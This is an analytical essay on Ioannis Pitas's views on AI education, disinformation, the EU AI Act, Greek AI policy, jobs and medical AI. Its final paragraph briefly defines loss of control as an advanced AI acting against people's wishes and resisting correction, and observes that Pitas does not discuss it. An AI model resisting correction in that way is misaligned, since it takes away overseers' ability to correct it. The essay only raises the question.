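In 2025, Pitas published an article in *Euclides γ΄*, a journal of the Greek Mathematical Society, that explains AI using only high-school mathematics. Its central idea is that almost anything can be represented as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A person's height and weight make a list of two numbers, a second of digitised speech makes one of 44,100, and a photograph of 6,000 by 8,000 pixels makes one of 48 million. The distance between two lists then measures how different the objects are, and a program can group similar objects or learn a boundary between classes.

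Language models are one application of this among many, and Pitas complains that the public and education policymakers mistake them for the whole field. He blames part of the confusion on ready-made software such as TensorFlow, which lets anyone with enough data and graphics processors train a neural network. This creates what he calls a harmful illusion that AI needs no mathematics. Someone without the mathematics can run the software but won't know what it is doing. For example, if only 1% of the patients in the data are ill, a disease detector that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time, and a student who has never studied probability might not notice the problem.

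He therefore wants schools to form informed citizens and scientists instead of training users. His proposals differ by level:

- In primary and secondary school, pupils would meet the same few ideas (similarity, grouping, abstraction, classification) several times at increasing difficulty, with links to language, biology and psychology. He notes that he is not a specialist in teaching methods.
- For university entrance, Greece would give informatics its own field in the national examinations. It now shares one with economics, which he blames for a sharp fall in new students' mathematical ability.
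- At university, every science would have compulsory courses in mathematics, computing and AI. A law student, for instance, could take AI as a minor subject.
- Vocational and adult courses would teach the basic concepts along with the tools.

Teachers would need retraining first. Pitas says that most Greek informatics teachers think of their subject as applications and programming. He also criticises teacher seminars that are held purely online and cover only language models.

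Pitas is cautious about distance learning, even though AIDA, the network he heads, does much of its teaching online. AI could let a few large institutions teach millions of people cheaply with virtual lecturers. He fears that most students will learn remotely, while those who can pay get small classes and good teachers and later become the elite. This objection mostly doesn't apply to AIDA because it teaches adults, and he accepts that remote teaching has had some success with them.

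### Language models in class

Pitas tells a parable about a company that sells the first pocket calculator. The calculator answers 1 + 1 correctly 99% of the time and otherwise gives 3 or 1,000. Everyone enjoys using it and debates how to catch its mistakes, while schools neglect arithmetic. In the end, hardly anyone knows enough mathematics to imagine a better machine.

He opposes banning language models and thinks pupils should learn to use them properly. The models can summarise and help with writing, but they also make copying easy. His main worry is that pupils usually can't recognise an invented answer, as an experienced user can in a familiar subject. Better models do not entirely remove this problem, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. He is also wary of personal digital tutors for young children, who might lose practice in thinking and talking to others.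 He would put the emphasis on classroom teaching.

His last argument is that schools that try to keep up with AI tools will always be behind, because the tools change every year while the science behind them changes over a decade or more. He adds that pupils learn the tools without help anyway. This argument is persuasive for mathematics but less so for judging a model's answers, which few pupils are likely to learn by themselves and which his own warning suggests they need to practise.

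### Is knowledge still made "by hand"?

Behind these proposals is Pitas's argument that society becomes exponentially more complex, and that the data describing it grow just as fast. Machine learning can extract information from the data automatically, but knowledge comes mainly from reasoning. In 2025 he wrote that people still produced knowledge and passed it on "by hand", so it grows only linearly. He thinks a true "knowledge society" would need knowledge to grow exponentially, and that civilisation could collapse without this growth, as he believes it did when Europe lost much of Greek and Roman learning between the 6th and 8th centuries.

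The claim of linear growth is weak. He bases it on the number of research papers and Wikipedia articles, although he also says there is no agreed way to measure knowledge. Even the number of papers doesn't clearly support him, since Lutz Bornmann and two colleagues estimated in 2021 that scientific publications grow by about 4% a year, which is exponential. The historical example fits western Europe better than humanity as a whole, because Byzantine and Arab scholars preserved much Greek learning.

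In mathematics, the claim that people produce knowledge by hand is out of date. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In October, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

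Pitas had allowed for something like this when he wrote that generative AI might partly automate the production of knowledge by connecting old ideas in new ways or carrying them from one field to another, as the best scientists often do. The October proof seems to go further. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a proof, while testing a new claim in medicine still requires patients and years of observation.

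The other half of his claim, that people pass knowledge on by hand, has held up better. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding. Pitas also defines knowledge in his slides as familiarity, awareness or understanding, so by his definition somebody still has to learn what AI has proved. This is a better reason to teach more mathematics than his claim that knowledge grows linearly.

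## What does he say about AI's effects on society and about European policy?

Pitas covers AI and society most fully in *Artificial Intelligence Science and Society*, four volumes for readers with no scientific training. He worked on them for two years and published the first edition in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. He later added material to the first volume on language models and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people. In an announcement of the updated book, Efi P (2025), in *All you want to know about AI*, gave the contents:

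| Part | Pages | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: Introduction to AI Science and Information Technology | 297 | Data, machine learning, computer vision, robotics, networks, language models |
| B: AI Science, Mind and Humans | 276 | Brain, senses, memory, consciousness, medicine, personal relations |
| C: AI Science and Society | 335 | Privacy, media, education, justice, work, politics, religion, war |
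| D: AI Science and the Environment | 177 | Biology, farming, climate, transport, energy, space |

He published all four through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, so no outside editor or reviewer had to approve them. He raises very large questions, such as whether people can build self-conscious machines, whether AI can help design new political systems, and whether life comes from the complexity of matter. On a lecture page at Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, he lists 16 such questions and admits that each needs a whole book. Part C alone covers 47 topics, from cryptocurrencies to religious art, in about seven pages each.

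The announcement calls the first edition "very prophetic" about AI art and the failure of the Metaverse, the virtual world that Facebook's owner was promoting. In his Greek slides, Pitas adds the failure of NFTs (tradable certificates for digital items) and the rise of large language models, the latter with three question marks. Some of this was easy to foresee, because by October 2022 the public was already using image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and NFT trading had fallen by more than 90% since January. The Metaverse forecast was bolder, because Facebook had renamed itself Meta only a year earlier.

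### Why disinformation spreads

Pitas begins his explanation of disinformation in *Social Impact of AI Science and Engineering* by arguing that the human brain can absorb only a little of the information around it, so somebody or something has to select it. Newspaper editors used to do this, and search engines and recommendation systems now do much of it. He calls all such filtering a form of censorship. He thinks no filter can be fully objective, because society has no single goal for it to serve.

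A recommendation system builds a profile of each user from past choices and a profile of each item, then matches the two. According to Pitas, it makes "absolutely no difference" in principle whether the items are products, news stories or politicians. Social media companies earn money from attention, so they rank posts by popularity, which doesn't measure truth. An angry post gets more reactions, so the system shows it to more people, who react in turn. Any two users are five or six contacts apart, so a false story can spread widely before anyone checks it. A small militant group can start this cycle by posting more than everyone else.

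Research on Twitter supports much of this. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found in 2018 that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. In 2019 Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 0.1% of the American users they studied shared nearly 80% of the fake news during the 2016 election.

But Grinberg's team also found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news, which fits less well with the blame Pitas puts on the general public. He writes that many people lack the knowledge, the mental capacity or the desire to understand a scientific explanation. In his Euronews op-ed *Artificial intelligence is not the new Tower of Babel*, Pitas (2023) said the biggest current threat from AI was that it could deceive too many citizens with "little or average education".

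Pitas also proposes a psychological condition, "Generalized OnLine Affect and Cognition disorder". He says constant information from phones and social media, combined with fear of the unknown, makes people generally suspicious of anything new, and so open to conspiracy theories. He calls it a real impairment, but it isn't a recognised diagnosis, and he gives no criteria for telling who has it.

His remedies are fact-checking, better regulation, breaking up monopolies, and education that stresses critical and abstract thinking. In an April 2026 lecture abstract, Pitas added that reducing digital inequality, including for women in many countries and for the Global South, would weaken the threat to democracy from disinformation and technophobia. By his own account, education can solve only part of the problem. He says even professionals struggle to detect deepfakes, and better schooling would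 not change how a company ranks posts.

### The AI Act

Pitas gave his main comments on European policy in an interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima. The interview is undated but almost certainly comes from spring 2025. The interviewer mentions the recent success of the Chinese model DeepSeek, the EU's plan to invest €200 billion in AI, and the European Commission's goal of making Europe the "AI continent", which were all in the news between January and April that year.

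He supports regulation in principle. He calls safety "a fundamental requirement" and says the American policy of leaving AI unregulated can be dangerous. He points to social media, which he says governments regulated too late, with a catastrophic impact, especially on young and vulnerable people. The size of that harm is disputed. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski estimated in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, although a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few teenagers. His point about timing is stronger. The EU adopted its main law on online platforms in 2022, some 16 years after Facebook opened to the public, but passed the AI Act less than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

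Pitas objects to the AI Act because it depends on the idea of risk, which he considers subjective. The Act classifies a system that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, but not one that suggests partners on a dating app. He predicts legal challenges and says that if the Commission loses even one, the Act "will collapse". He wants legislation based on "stable and provable principles".

The comparison makes sense to an engineer, because both systems match profiles in similar ways. The Act, however, classifies AI mainly by use. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and policing. The list includes recruitment but not dating. Lawmakers could reasonably treat them differently, since an employer's software can shut people out of paid work without their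 knowing why. But Pitas has a point that a bad match can also do great harm, and his slides raise the question of whether people should let software choose their mates at all.

The list also limits how much subjectivity matters in practice. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and lawmakers used their judgment to decide which uses to include. A company that sells recruitment software doesn't have to judge the risk again, because it can look up its product. Some judgment is still needed to apply an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow clerical task. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people, so most software that ranks candidates stays high-risk.

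One lost case is therefore unlikely to bring down the Act. The deadline for a direct challenge to the Act in the EU's courts passed in autumn 2024, before the interview. A company can still challenge a decision in a national court, which can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the rule behind that decision is valid. If the company won, the court would probably interpret one entry on the list more narrowly or, at worst, strike it out. The bans on certain uses, the rules for general-purpose models and the rest of the list would remain. The court did strike down a whole directive on storing phone and internet records in 2014, but the flaw in that case affected the entire measure. The court also gives lawmakers wide discretion over complicated technical choices.

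Lawmakers have done more to hold back the Act than any court. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The makers of employers' software thus have another 16 months to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Pitas had asked for "adjustments" to the Act, but this one changes the timetable and keeps the distinction he criticised.

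### Personal data

Pitas also told To Vima that European technology policy puts "political correctness", such as the protection of personal data, ahead of using Europe's data. He said that health systems hold records that could support a thriving market in medical AI, but that Europe stands still while American companies such as OpenAI exploit its data.

There is evidence that data protection has drawbacks. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Large companies can also afford lawyers more easily than a Greek start-up.

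The case for data protection is especially strong in health, the field he chose. In 2020 a hacker blackmailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, with stolen notes from their sessions. Patients who fear such blackmail may tell their doctors less, which also makes their records less useful for research. The GDPR also applies to American companies that offer services to people in Europe, so weakening it would help those companies too.

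The law allows medical research with patient data, but the process for getting access is slow and differs between countries. The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, should help by letting researchers and companies apply to analyse health data in secure computing environments, with names removed. Most of these rules apply only from March 2029, so his complaint about speed still holds.

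Pitas is much more worried about privacy in his slides than he was in the interview. In the slides, he describes free web services as a way of cheating users out of their data, calls market regulation too weak, and wants people to be able to protect their data and earn money from it. He suggests using blockchain for this, which is an awkward choice because blockchain records are hard to delete and the GDPR often gives people the right to have their data deleted.

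### Pharos

Pharos is the EU-backed "AI factory" in Greece, a centre that offers computing power and support for AI development. Pitas welcomed it but said he had seen no specific plan for producing knowledge, services or products, and no serious consultation with research institutions and companies. He expected few new jobs. He also questioned the plan to build Greek language models when Greece could use existing ones such as OpenAI's. He said centres like this lose their value so quickly that the benefits must come within three years.

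The government launched the Pharos project on 15 April 2025 with a budget of €30 million over 36 months, half of it European money, according to EuroCC Greece (2025). In early 2026, government minister Akis Skertsos said in To Vima's *Greece launches PHAROS AI Factory to boost innovation* that a new state company would run Pharos, with a business plan and a focus on health, Greek language and culture, and sustainability. Daedalus, the supercomputer at its centre, was due to start in May 2026. EKT's *"PHAROS" Emerges as an Artificial Intelligence Hub in Southeastern Europe* reports approval for linked centres in Cyprus, Malta, North Macedonia and Serbia.

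The first results are modest. At an investors' meeting covered in Euro2day's *Papastergiou* (2026), the head of Pharos, Aphrodite Sevasti, announced its first four clients and "the first open model for the Greek language". But the Athena Research Center, a partner in Pharos, had already released an open Greek model, Meltemi, in 2024. Its developers trained an existing French model further on Greek text, which is close to what Pitas recommended. An open model also has an advantage over renting OpenAI's, since a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patient data there.

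Pharos now has an organisation and a list of services, so part of his criticism is out of date. Whether it leads to products depends on its clients, and it has only four, which is too few to tell. Three years is a pessimistic lifetime for the hardware, as large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. The project's schedule is tighter, since Daedalus, if it started on time, would have less than two years before the project's 36 months run out in April 2028.

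Pitas would prefer Greece to invest in "knowledge-intensive" rather than capital-intensive technology. He suggested drones and autonomous boats or ground vehicles, and pointed to Turkey's success with cheap military drones. This is sensible for a country with little capital, but he isn't a neutral judge, because his own lab had drones for natural disasters to offer. He also said that 11% of the world's top computer science researchers are Greek, without giving a source or explaining whom he counted.

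### Jobs and diagnosis

In the 2023 op-ed, Pitas predicted that AI would have a very positive effect on work in the medium to long run. He said in To Vima that AI threatens mental work more than manual work, citing translation and computer animation, and that smart robots would spread the effect to other jobs.

He seems to be right about translation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translators' jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Evidence from call centres is more mixed. The data firm Revelio Labs estimated in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for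 less pay. Yet the industry association in the Philippines counted about 60,000 additional workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). None of this settles Pitas's long-run forecast, which he gave without a date or measure.

Pitas expected AI to improve medical diagnosis by advising doctors within two years, or by about spring 2027. He expected slower progress in treatment planning and surgery because the technology was less ready and costs were high.

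AI has arguably already gone further in diagnosis than Pitas predicted. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials, and on 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%. These results don't show how much patients gain when a busy hospital uses the system, which was the improvement he had in mind.

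The use of AI in treatment has also advanced faster than he expected in at least one narrow area. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that an AI system in Utah can now prescribe acne treatments without the patient seeing a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments, and a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients.

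### Should people fear advanced AI?

Pitas's short answer in his Greek slides is no, provided people understand the present well. In the slides for his proposal to make AI a separate discipline, he says AGI will most probably be very different from human intelligence. Aeroplanes differ from birds although both obey the same laws of physics, and computers likewise differ from brains. He rates memory as easy to build into machines, consciousness as "doable?" and "real intelligence" as "difficult?". He gives no date for AGI.

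Pitas thinks many people already can't tell a machine's behaviour from a person's, because they lack education, interact with the machine remotely, and mistake its errors for imagination or its claimed feelings for real ones. He distinguishes the public's "technophobia" from a "scientific" kind among researchers, and warns that any technophobia can be socially destructive.

The op-ed was his reply to the second group. He opens with a parable about a city whose builders build ever taller towers with the same old techniques. Cracks appear, nobody understands why the towers stand, and the government is too busy to act. He accepts that nobody knows why large language models work so well or whether they have a limit, and he worries that criminals could make "AI bombs". But he rejects even a temporary pause in research, because he thinks an ever more complex society can't cope without AI and better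 education.

This argument shows why people want AI, but it doesn't show that a company has to train its next model this year. Pitas also called the proposal he was answering a six-month ban on AI research, but the open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. His comparison with nuclear weapons weakens his case too. He says humanity dealt with scientists' fears about them rather satisfactorily, but it did so partly through treaties that banned most tests and restricted who could have the weapons.

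In his slides, Pitas says that governments should regulate the deployment of AI and can delay it temporarily, and that countries should handle the geopolitical side together. He also proposes an international register of AI systems and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. He wants parliaments and elected governments to have the first say on research with far-reaching effects. He also wants key technologies to be open, with compulsory licences and compensation for the companies that developed them. Criminals could use open systems too, but he doesn't explain how to reconcile this openness with his fear of "AI bombs".

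Pitas says very little about loss of control, the possibility that an advanced AI system could act against people's wishes and resist correction. In the slides, the op-ed and the interview, he doesn't discuss whether this could happen, how likely it is or how to prevent it. The falling towers in his parable stand for technology that fails, and the "AI bombs" for people who misuse it. His opposition to a pause doesn't reveal his view on loss of control, because someone could take the danger seriously and still think a pause wouldn't help.
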